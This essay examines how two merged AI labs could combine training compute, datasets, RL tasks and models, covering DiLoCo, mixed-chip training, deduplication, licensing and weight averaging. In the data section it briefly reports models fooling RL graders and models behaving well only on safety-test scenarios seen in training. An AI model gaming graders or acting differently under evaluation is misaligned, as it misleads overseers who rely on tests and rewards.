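A single training run might not be able to use the full 3,450 units in the example. The specialised plan uses 300,000 A chips and 50,000 B chips for training. In a synchronous run, every chip finishes its part of a step before any chip starts the next. If each chip received the same amount of data, the A chips would wait for the slower B chips, and the total would fall to 350 × 9 = 3,150. Engineers could avoid this by giving each B chip 10% less data, but they can't plan for a chip that suddenly slows down or fails.

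If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 300,000 chips has a failure about every 105 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated such a run at Google in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They found that an ordinary synchronous system would spend only 57% of its time on useful work, while a system that could keep running with fewer chips during repairs would reach 80%. They deliberately assumed a harsh failure rate.

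Training across distant sites adds communication time. A full set of corrections for the hypothetical model with 400 billion weights is 800 gigabytes. If k sites pass their corrections around a ring, each site sends 2(k − 1)/k times that amount, which is 800 gigabytes for two sites and 1,400 for eight. Each exchange takes the amount of data divided by the bandwidth, plus the signal's travel time. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, two sites would need 64 seconds and eight would need 112, while a training step takes only five seconds.

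Travel time is a minor problem. Light in a fibre covers a kilometre in about five microseconds, so a round trip between sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes 10 milliseconds. Two sites would need about 27 terabits a second to complete the exchange in a quarter of a second, or 5% of a step. That is 270 times the bandwidth of the 100-gigabit link, but a lab could buy it. The research group Epoch AI assumes in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second, or about 51 terabits a second in total. It estimates that burying new fibre costs about $53,000 a kilometre, which comes to $53 million for this route.

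Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to a much larger run, with 72 trillion weights and 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. At six petabits a second, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. The network would cost roughly $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links require permits, add points of failure and complicate the software.

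Several companies already train across sites. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that Google trains its largest Gemini models synchronously across several metropolitan areas. He said a delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters when a training step takes several seconds. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights, nearly as large as the invented model, across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites built to support a single job, and GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites about 700 miles apart.

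These companies planned their networks for this purpose and used one maker's chips. A merged lab would start with sites that different landlords had built for different customers, and it might wait years for fibre to connect them.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a Google training method that needs far less bandwidth. Each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The system averages these differences across the sites and uses the average to update a shared model, usually with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. Each site then copies the shared model and begins another H steps.

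With H = 30, the invented run would exchange data every 150 seconds instead of every five. Two sites would then need about 43 gigabits a second. But if they exchanged everything at once, they would still have to pause training until the exchange finished. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. With 24 fragments and one exchange per step, the two sites would need a steady 53 gigabits a second. Cutting each number from 16 bits to four would reduce that to 13 gigabits a second, which fits easily on the 100-gigabit link.

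The saving has a drawback, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect with H = 30. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the final prediction error compared with ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

| Weights in the model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
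|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and it disappears with two copies. Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo would also beat ordinary training at 4 billion and 10 billion weights, and confirmed this by training models of both sizes.

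An increase of 1.1% matters because reducing the error by even 1% takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from the same results that going from one copy to eight is like dividing the computing power by 1.5. If that held for the specialised plan, 3,450 units of training spread over eight sites would be worth only 2,300. The A chips alone would do better if fast links connected them. A merged lab would therefore want to divide a run among two or three large sites instead of using chips from every site.

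The original method also makes every site wait for the slowest at each exchange, which *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* identifies as a weakness. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed the need to wait for the slowest site in a system called Decoupled DiLoCo. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for more if it has time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. In the simulation with 300,000 chips, dividing the run into eight independent groups raised useful work from 80% to 96%.

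Google's newer results show almost no loss of quality with eight groups. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training. Models with up to 9 billion weights also did about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Results were more uneven after further training. The 5-billion-weight model scored lower than its ordinarily trained equivalent on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also cites an earlier study, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), which found that its own version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

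Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across distant parts of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that links of two to five gigabits a second were enough and that the run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronous training. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the conventional run had to use the same low-bandwidth links, and a lab planning a synchronous run would pay for better ones. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived".

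The 12-billion-parameter model is only about one thirty-third the size of the invented one. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet, took about one six-hundredth as many operations as the invented run. The trend with size is encouraging, but nobody has published a comparison at frontier scale.

Some researchers also dislike training whose results depend on timing. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini with Dean, told Patel that he was much happier once Google moved to synchronous training, because he could repeat his experiments. Dean suggested recording the order of the updates so that engineers could replay a run. Decoupled DiLoCo now does this, and a replay gives exactly the same weights. Engineers can also write an artificial record and use it for two runs with different settings. This partly answers Shazeer's objection that timing would spoil such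 comparisons.

### One model on several types of chip

Most experiments with mixed chips use pipeline parallelism because it requires little data to pass between different vendors' chips. The chips running each group of layers can keep using their own vendor's communication library.

In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues connected eight Nvidia H200s to eight AMD MI325Xs. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, giving the Nvidia chips slightly more layers. The mixed system reached 98% of the Nvidia system's throughput on one model and 94% on the other, apparently measured per chip. The AMD chips alone had come within about 8% of Nvidia's speed, so these good results show only that connecting two similar kinds of chip reduces throughput only slightly. The team also had to fix frequent hangs, even though the two vendors' communication libraries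 have very similar programming interfaces.

In the largest experiment, a team from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a model with 100 billion weights on 1,024 chips of four kinds (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *H2*). They got up to 16% more throughput than they expected from the same chips working in separate groups. Mixing can help because chips have different strengths, and a good plan can give each chip the layers that suit it. One of the four kinds had 96 gigabytes of memory but modest speed, while another was almost three times as fast but had only 32 gigabytes.

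A plan that ignores memory can leave the faster chip underused. In the example from *MemX*, the faster of two GPUs has half as much memory as the other. Based on speed alone, it should process 21 of a model's 32 layers, but only eight fit in its memory. The slower GPU then has to process 24 layers instead of 11, so each step takes more than twice as long as it would without the memory limit. The lab could add more of the faster chips or split the layers another way, but it would not anticipate the problem if it considered only speed.

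Different chips also give slightly different numbers. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion weights for 300 steps on each kind of chip and compared the error with that of an Nvidia A100. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, and they accepted anything below 1.5%. A 1.5% limit is loose for a frontier lab, since the whole penalty for dividing the 2.4-billion-weight model into eight copies was 1.1%. Some of the difference between chips may be random noise that does no lasting harm, but 300 steps are too few to be sure.

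Communication between different vendors' chips has also improved. *HetCCL* (2026) presents a library that lets them exchange data directly. With an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing one of two Nvidia servers with a server from another vendor made each step only 7.6% longer. Using four mixed servers instead of two Nvidia ones raised throughput by 56%, though it doubled the number of servers.

DiLoCo may suit a merged lab better, because each site can use one type of chip and its own kernels, and the sites exchange only weights. Google tested this by training a small model on two generations of TPU, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest. When the system waited for every group, it did useful work only 84% of the time. When it accepted each group's update immediately, it never stopped, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short waiting period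 raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

Both generations of TPU use Google's compiler, so this test was easier than the one a merged lab would face. None of these experiments combined TPUs with Nvidia GPUs. A lab that did so would need two complete versions of the training code that matched closely enough to train the same model, so it would still have to do most of the porting.

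### Work that suits a mixed fleet

Inference spreads easily over different chips because they don't have to keep pace with each other. A slower chip handles fewer requests. The lab still has to port the model to each type of chip and check that the answers are equally good.

Much of reinforcement learning works the same way, since any chip that runs the model can generate attempts. These chips send back only text, which takes up little space, so only the chips that update the weights need fast links to each other.

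*StreamRL* (2025) reports an experiment that ran the two halves of reinforcement learning in different data centres. Nvidia H800s updated the model, while 32 H20s, which are slower at arithmetic but have fast memory, generated the attempts. Throughput per dollar rose by between 23% and 31%. Even with a model of 72 billion weights, sending the new weights over an 80-gigabit-per-second link took less than ten seconds, under 2% of each round.

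The saving comes from how a model generates text. For every new token, the chip must read all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes each, the weights of Qwen3-8B take up 16 gigabytes, which an H800 needs about five milliseconds to read. The speed of reading from memory usually limits the chip more than the speed of its arithmetic, even though one reading can serve a hundred attempts at once. Updating the weights depends much more on arithmetic.

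*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie et al., 2026) lists the speeds and prices of three accelerators. The last two rows of this table are speed divided by price.

| | BI-V150 | A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 800 | 1,935 | 3,350 |
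| Cost per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Arithmetic per dollar of hourly cost | 436 | 467 | 495 |
| Bandwidth per dollar of hourly cost | 3,636 | 2,888 | 1,675 |

As in the example with types A and B, each chip has its own strength: for the same money, the H800 gives slightly more arithmetic, but the BI-V150 gives more than twice as much memory bandwidth. The best chip also depends on the task. *RollArt* (2025) compares equal-cost groups of H800s and H20s and finds that the H800s took about half as long as the H20s when the model mostly read. When it mostly wrote, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s.

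Attempts vary widely in length, and a few long ones can delay the next round. The chip also has to read stored information about each attempt's text so far, and that information grows with the text. Li and colleagues therefore move long attempts to the chips with the fastest memory and fill the cheaper chips with many short ones. Their system generated up to 48% more tokens than the best alternative and finished the slowest attempts up to 64% sooner.

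Reinforcement learning can also tolerate some delay. According to Epoch AI, labs often let chips generate attempts with weights that are two to five updates old, which leaves time to send new weights. Training for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, used more than 800 machines over the internet in this way, and generating the attempts took four times as much computing power as training on them. With mixed chips, small numerical differences between generation and training can still build up over a long attempt. But a pooled fleet becomes more useful as generating text makes up a larger share of a lab's work.

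### Large runs, experiments and office politics

A plan might give a job 60% of its time on one type of chip and 40% on another. The Gavel scheduler carries out such a plan in rounds of up to 20 minutes. Before each round, it compares the time each job has had on each type of chip with the time the plan calls for, and gives priority to the jobs furthest behind. Jobs can be stopped safely because the software saves a checkpoint. Gavel improved measures such as average completion time by a factor of up to 1.4 on a small physical cluster and up to 3.5 in a simulation of a larger one.

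This suits experiments, but a frontier run would be unlikely to switch chips every 20 minutes. A merged lab would probably reserve a fixed block for its largest run and let a scheduler share out the rest. It could still lend the run extra chips at night, when customers were asleep. If inference demand in the example then fell from 2,250 to 1,350 units, 100,000 B chips would become free for training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated such a daily cycle with a small model. When the number of chips doubled for part of the run, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the usual time, while ordinary training saved no time because reorganising took so long. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network between its sites that can shift capacity among pretraining, reinforcement learning and other work.

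Experiments are harder to include in the calculation because nobody knows their value in advance. Shazeer described how researchers try ideas in runs of an hour or two, scale up the promising ones, then test whether they work together. Asked how often good ideas fail to combine, he said "50% of the time". A lab needs to keep some chips back from the main run for experiments, or it would have little new to put into the next one. But if it spread all its chips over thousands of small tests, it might never learn which ideas work at scale.

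A merger would increase the competition for the largest training run. Two labs that each trained a flagship model would train one together, with perhaps twice as many researchers hoping to contribute. Shazeer said that every researcher wants his own inventions in the final system, and each addition makes it slower and riskier. He added that his colleagues had worked together well, but he was one of the people in charge. Labs publish very little about how they settle these disputes.

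Managers have to choose a rule for sharing chips, which software can then apply. Giving each team the same number of chips may be unfair if one team's chips are much slower for its work. Narayanan and colleagues found that one image model ran nearly ten times as fast on a newer GPU as on an old one, while a reinforcement learning model ran only twice as fast. Their scheduler, Gavel, can compare teams by how much work they get done rather than by how many chips they have. It can also divide a fleet among departments, then divide each department's share among its jobs.

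In a merged lab, the departments might be the former labs. If each kept the chips it had brought, total training in the example would stay at 2,700 units. If each received half of both types, they could still reach 3,450 units together, but neither would have enough chips for the largest possible run. Under the specialised plan, if the labs went on training separate models on their own chips, the lab that brought type A would get 3,000 units of training and the other only 450, because most of the second lab's chips would be serving both labs' customers. The second lab's researchers would probably accept this only if they had a say in what the A chips trained.

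## Could the labs' training data be pooled?

Two merged labs could copy all their training data into one store within weeks. Much of the text would be duplicated, though, and some of the rest came with conditions on who may use it. The tasks and graders for reinforcement learning take up far less space but may be worth more.

### What the labs hold

The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarise their models' training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, partners' archives, private datasets, users' conversations, text written by models, and material from vendors and professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is similar but adds "acquired physical texts", presumably printed works that Anthropic bought and scanned. Each company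 used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no public dataset but mentions chats with Gemini and data from Google's business operations and workforce.

Outsiders can't calculate the overlap from these summaries, so the table gives only rough judgements. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found that no developer lists the websites it crawls and that most don't give the version of Common Crawl they used. Developers have a reason to be vague, because they regard the choice and treatment of training data as core intellectual capital, according to a law firm's analysis reported by PYMNTS.

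| Kind of data | Likely overlap | What a merger would add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | High before filtering, lower after it | Pages that one lab missed or threw away | Duplicates and different filters |
| Licensed archives | Partial, as some publishers sell to several labs | Archives that only one lab has | Licences that cover one company |
| Scanned or purchased books | Probably high for well-known titles | Rarer titles | Scanning errors that hide duplicates |
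| User conversations | Almost none | A great deal | Promises to users and privacy law |
| Human demonstrations and ratings | Low, though the labs share suppliers | A moderate amount | Raters who followed different instructions |
| Tasks and graders for reinforcement learning | High for public maths problems, low for tasks built in-house | Probably the most valuable material | Checking quality, and keeping tests separate |
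| Text written by models | Almost none word for word | Little that the merged lab could not generate again | Whether one model should learn from another's outputs |

### How much new text would there be?

Suppose two labs each have 10 trillion tokens of text, and 80% of each collection also appears in the other. The combined collection has 8 trillion shared tokens plus 2 trillion unique to each lab, or 12 trillion in total, so each lab gains only 20%. In general, a second collection of size B adds (1 − s) × B tokens, where s is the share of it that the first lab already has.

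Even that 20% might not improve the model much. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models saw the same text up to four times with hardly any loss in performance. To reach the 15 trillion tokens needed for the hypothetical run described earlier, one lab would go through its own collection 1.5 times and the merged lab would go through the combined one 1.25 times, both well under four. The extra text would help more where material is scarce, as in smaller languages.

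Real collections may overlap less than 80%. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) combined public web collections that different groups had built. Removing near-duplicates cut the total by 41% in Arabic, 45% in Turkish and 42% in Hindi. One Arabic collection kept 94% of its documents, while another kept only 56%. Some of that gap may come from the order of processing, because the software kept whichever copy it reached first.

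Labs can also start from the same pages and end up with different text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three programs that extract text from web pages on the same crawl, then applied the same filters to each result. Of the pages that passed the filters, 61% passed with only one program's text. Combining the results gave up to 71% more tokens than the usual method of using one program, or 58% more after another round of removing duplicates, and models trained on the combined text did about as well on benchmarks. A merged lab would probably gain a lot of web text this way, but either lab could get much of that gain alone by running more extraction programs on its own crawl.

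A merger would add more where one lab had crawled unusual sources. For example, *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs, 88% of which have no near match in three general collections. OpenAI may also have older pages, since it dates its crawled data from about March 2013 and Anthropic's crawler started in March 2024. However, Common Crawl may have saved many of the same pages.

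### Combining the text

The first job is to remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of an open model did this after basic filtering of 252.6 billion web documents. They removed exact copies, then near copies, then passages repeated across documents.

Many teams find near copies with MinHash. In Alrashed and Orabona's version, the software cuts each document into overlapping strings of five characters. A hash function turns each string into a random-looking number, and the software keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity s, which is the number of strings they share divided by the number that appear in either. The software repeats this with 112 hash functions, in 14 groups of eight, and compares two documents more closely if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of such a match is 1 −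 (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 92% when s is 0.8 but 5% when s is 0.5. The software can therefore ignore most pairs, which matters when there are billions of documents.

Deduplication software can miss copies of the same scanned book. If two labs scan the same page and each scan gets 1% of the characters wrong, in different places, the similarity between the scans is about 0.83. With 2% wrong it falls to 0.69, so software that counts only pairs above 0.8 as duplicates would keep both.

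Removing every duplicate can make training data worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) notes that models trained on FineWeb, a public web collection, did worse when its makers removed duplicates across the whole collection than when they removed them only within each crawl. One possible reason is that good pages are duplicated more often. Alrashed and Orabona trained a model only on Arabic documents that appeared in at least two collections, and it scored 0.161 on their tests, against 0.154 for the best single collection. A merged lab could similarly give extra weight to pages that both labs' filters had kept. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a compromise, which is to remove near-duplicates everywhere and then choose which documents to repeat.

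The labs' filters would often select different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares two programs that pick out high-quality pages from the same crawl. Only 368 web domains were among the 1,000 that each program favoured most. Formatting also affects what a filter accepts. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that about 7% of documents would go from rejected to accepted by one popular filter if they were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. If the labs store text in different formats, running one lab's filter over the other's files would therefore give misleading scores.

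If both labs had kept the original web pages, the merged lab would do better to extract the text from them again. It could then also choose the best extraction program for each kind of page. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on pages with tables scored 11.9 on questions about tables when one program had extracted the text, but 1.6 when another had, because the second program usually deleted the tables.

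Next, the lab must decide how much of each kind of text to use. Chen and colleagues train many small models on different mixtures, then fit an equation that predicts performance from the proportions and use it to find the best mixture. This takes about 3 × (m + 1) small models for m kinds of text, or 195 for 64 kinds. When a new dataset arrives, the lab can keep the old datasets in the same proportions to one another. If the old mixture was 60% web pages, 30% code and 10% books, and a new archive gets 20%, the others shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%. Over five such updates, this shortcut kept 95% of the benefit of recalculating the whole mixture while using 74% fewer small models.

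A merger would change the web pages, code and books all at once, so the shortcut would save less. But the full method needs little computing power. If the test models had 30 million weights, as in *Olmix*, 195 runs would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the invented run. A frontier lab would probably use larger test models, since Chen and colleagues checked their mixtures only on models with a billion weights.

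### Why tasks and graders may be worth more

A task and its grader often come packaged with the software the model has to use, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, found that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

If each lab has 100,000 tasks and only 10% overlap, each gains 90,000 tasks, or 90%, compared with 20% for the text. Buying that many would cost between $18 million and $180 million, which either lab could afford, so the merger would mainly save time. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work limits how fast anyone can produce good tasks.

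Models also use up tasks faster than text. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at a task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. With 16 attempts and a success rate of p, the chance that some attempts succeed and others fail is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 28% when p is 2%, almost 100% when p is 50%, and 15% when p is 99%. Labs may drop a task earlier, at a success rate of about 70%, to make room for harder ones. The other lab's tasks are therefore valuable only if they are hard enough for the merged lab's best model.

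An overlap of 10% may also be too low an estimate. The data company Mercor sells to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Some suppliers sell the same task to several labs, and charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights. Public task collections overlap too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that removing duplicates from open collections cut the number of maths problems by 27.2% and coding problems by 7.5%, even though the only questions removed were those that contained another question word for word.

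The merged lab would have to recheck the tasks before using them, because a model may fool a grader in a way that the other lab's models never found. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named models fooling graders as a top concern. They cite an estimate of $2,400 of computing power per task, so training on a bad task can waste more money than the task cost to buy. The estimate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* by Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks. Still, moving tasks should be easier than moving kernels, because many tasks come in a sealed package with their own operating system and tools.

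Human ratings are harder to combine. If one lab told its raters to favor refusing risky questions and the other told its raters to favor answering them carefully, a model trained on both sets of ratings would get contradictory feedback. Anthropic also trains its models to follow its own written constitution. The merged lab would have to agree on one set of instructions, then discard or redo the ratings that conflicted with it.

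### What has to stay out of training

Labs keep test questions out of their training data so that a model can't learn the answers in advance. Each lab has held back different questions, so one lab's training data may include questions from the other's private test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the other lab trained on 150 of them. If a model trained on the pooled data gets 90% of those 150 right and 60% of the rest, it scores 64.5%, and the merged lab might mistake the extra 4.5 points for progress.

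Suppliers make such leaks more likely. Huxiu reports that some Chinese data companies sell practice questions from the same sources as well-known benchmarks, and reword questions to help developers raise their scores. A simple text search misses reworded questions, while a looser search flags different questions that merely begin the same way. Public benchmarks are also unreliable for other reasons. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and an audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked.

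Before training on the pooled data, the merged lab would need to list both labs' tests, search both training datasets for the test questions, and have people review doubtful matches. It could then remove any questions it found from future training data. Existing models would already have learned from them, so the lab would need new questions to compare those models fairly.

Safety tests need the same care, because a model that has seen a test scenario in training may behave well only in that scenario. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after release to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. A merged lab would need such a record for every test from both labs.

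Labs leave some gaps in their data deliberately. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. If the other lab's data contained such tasks, pooling could give the next model the skills Anthropic had tried to limit.

### Licences and promises to users

Publishers' archives could be hard to share even where both labs want them. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) lists more than 40 deals, the largest being News Corp's with OpenAI, reportedly worth over $250 million across five years. The Associated Press has agreements with both OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI's agreement with Axel Springer is not exclusive, as Fortune (2023) reported. A non-exclusive agreement leaves the publisher free to sell to other labs, but it does not by itself give OpenAI the right to pass the archive on.

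The licensing contracts are mostly secret. Practical Law's *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry* (2024) explains that a licence may limit data to a particular project, and that older licences usually neither permit nor forbid AI training. If OpenAI and Anthropic became subsidiaries of one parent, OpenAI could probably keep using the archives it has licensed for its own models. The right to use licensed data in a joint model could depend on which company trained it. If OpenAI did all the training, its licences might cover the work, but Anthropic's might not.

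The merged lab could afford to renegotiate its licensing deals with publishers. News Corp's deal is worth about $50 million a year, which is tiny compared with what the labs spend on computing power. But one new deal could reopen others. PYMNTS's *AP’s Licensing Deal With OpenAI Includes First-Mover Safeguard* says the Associated Press reportedly secured the right to change its terms if another publisher got a better deal.

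Website owners can also treat the labs differently. Many use a file called robots.txt to specify what each crawler may collect. If a site blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but admits Anthropic's ClaudeBot, pooling would give OpenAI pages that the owner tried to keep from it. The merged lab would need to know which crawler collected each page.

User conversations have the strictest conditions. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback. OpenAI may use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex unless users opt out, and Google's training setting is on by default for most Gemini users, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Model Training Using Conversation Data*. Permissions can also differ within one product. ConductAtlas reports that Google may use chats in Gemini's Notebooks to improve its models but does not train directly on files that users add as sources. A merged lab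 would therefore have to label each item with its permissions, because one setting per user would not be enough.

Someone with accounts at both labs may have opted out at only one. To apply the stricter choice everywhere, the merged lab would have to work out that both accounts belonged to the same person, which would itself intrude on their privacy.

Business customers' data would add little, because the labs mostly promise not to train on it. OpenAI trains on API data only if the customer opts in, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party profile of the model. Customers also watch these terms closely. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected when Anthropic said in June 2026 that it might keep all traffic to its newest models for 30 days to detect misuse, and that Anthropic later offered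 an alternative.

In the EU, data-protection law also restricts companies from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. ConductAtlas notes that this rule already bears on Google's use of Gemini chats for training. A merged lab could argue that its purpose, improving AI models, was the same as before. Users could reply that they had trusted one company with their conversations, but not its rival. Until regulators or courts settled the question, it would be safer to keep each lab's conversations in a separate store, where staff could study them and write new tasks about common failures without copying anything a user had written.

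The merged lab would also have to track where its data came from after pooling it. If a user asks for deletion or a licence ends, engineers must find every copy of the data, including passages in processed datasets and backups. They can leave it out of the next training run, but a model already trained on it is much harder to correct.

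## Can the labs' trained models be combined, distilled or reused?

A merged lab could train one rival's model on the outputs of the other's, which is called distillation, but it could not usefully average the weights of their best models. Its training material for distillation, which would include the models' full reasoning, would be better than any outsider's. Safety training would be harder to carry over than skills such as coding or mathematics.

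### Averaging weights

The simplest way to combine models A and B is to average each weight in A with the corresponding weight in B:

θ = (1 − λ) × θ_A + λ × θ_B

θ stands for all the weights of a model, and λ is B's share, between 0 and 1. Averaging takes almost no computing power, and the result needs no more to run than either original. But the averaged model can be useless even if A and B do exactly the same thing.

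In an example network with two neurons, each neuron multiplies the input x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs.

| | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 | Neuron outputs for x = 3 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | −1 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Model B | −1 | 1 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

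Both models remove the minus sign from any negative number, but averaging their weights produces a model that always outputs zero. Model B has the same neurons as Model A in the opposite order, so averaging mixes neurons that have different functions. Larger networks have far more possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10 to the power of 55,109 for ResNet50, an image-recognition network. Labs start training from random weights, so two separately trained models will almost certainly have different orders.

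Averaging models' weights often works if the models were fine-tuned (trained further) from the same pretrained model, because their neurons mostly keep the functions they learned in pretraining. *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often gave a better result than picking the best one. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that companies often use this method for their best models.

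Merging works less well when the versions have learned different skills. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving one skill by merging makes another worse. One reason may be dilution, since a plain average of five specialists keeps only a fifth of what each one changed. Engineers can instead add a larger share of each specialist's changes to the common ancestor. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that some of the best combinations were made this way, but that the shares were hard to choose in advance.

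### Aligning the neurons first

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to undo the difference in neuron order. Their fastest method searches for the order of B's neurons that makes B's weights most similar to A's, then averages the two models. The search takes seconds. They measured success by the loss barrier, the highest error of any blend of the two models minus the average error of the originals.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the barrier disappeared for wide networks but not for narrow ones. On ImageNet, a harder set, it fell by 67%. In the experiment most like a merger of labs, two networks were trained on different halves of an image collection, each with many examples of some classes and few of others. The merged network had a lower prediction error on the whole collection than either original, but it did not classify more images correctly, and it did worse than a network trained on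 all the data.

Language models are harder to align because they have more ways to store the same function. For example, engineers can rotate the list of numbers that represents each token, as long as they adjust every layer to match. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) searched for such rotations and for matching neurons. They changed both models gradually until blends of the two made fewer errors. The table shows the loss barrier for pairs of models from the open Pythia family.

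| Method | 160 million weights | 410 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Matching similar weights | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Li and Shen's method | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

This is a big improvement on earlier methods, but a barrier of 0.23 is still large for a frontier lab. At that barrier, the worst blend gives the correct next token about 21% less probability than the originals typically do. If the originals had an error of 2, the blend's error would be more than 11% higher. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another open model, so size alone does not determine whether the method works.

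Rival labs' flagship models would not meet the method's requirements. Li and Shen designed it mainly for models with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenizers. If one model represents each token by 16,384 numbers and the other by 12,288, their matrices have different shapes and cannot be averaged. Even if the shapes matched, row 5,000 of the vocabulary table might stand for "river" in one model and "invoice" in the other. *NinaXander* (2026) instead leaves both models' weights unchanged and converts the internal values of one into a form that part of the other can use. This research is too early to base plans for a flagship model on.

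A merged lab could still use averaging once it had chosen a common base model. The two former rivals could fine-tune copies of that base separately, on different chips if necessary, and then average the results. This would help with the next generation of models but not with those the labs already had.

### Distillation

A distilled model, called the student, learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher. The two can have completely different architectures. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use "distillation" for two different techniques.

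In the looser sense of distillation, the student trains on text the teacher has written. The loss is the same as in pretraining, −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token y.

In the original sense, the student copies the teacher's probabilities for every token that could come next. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

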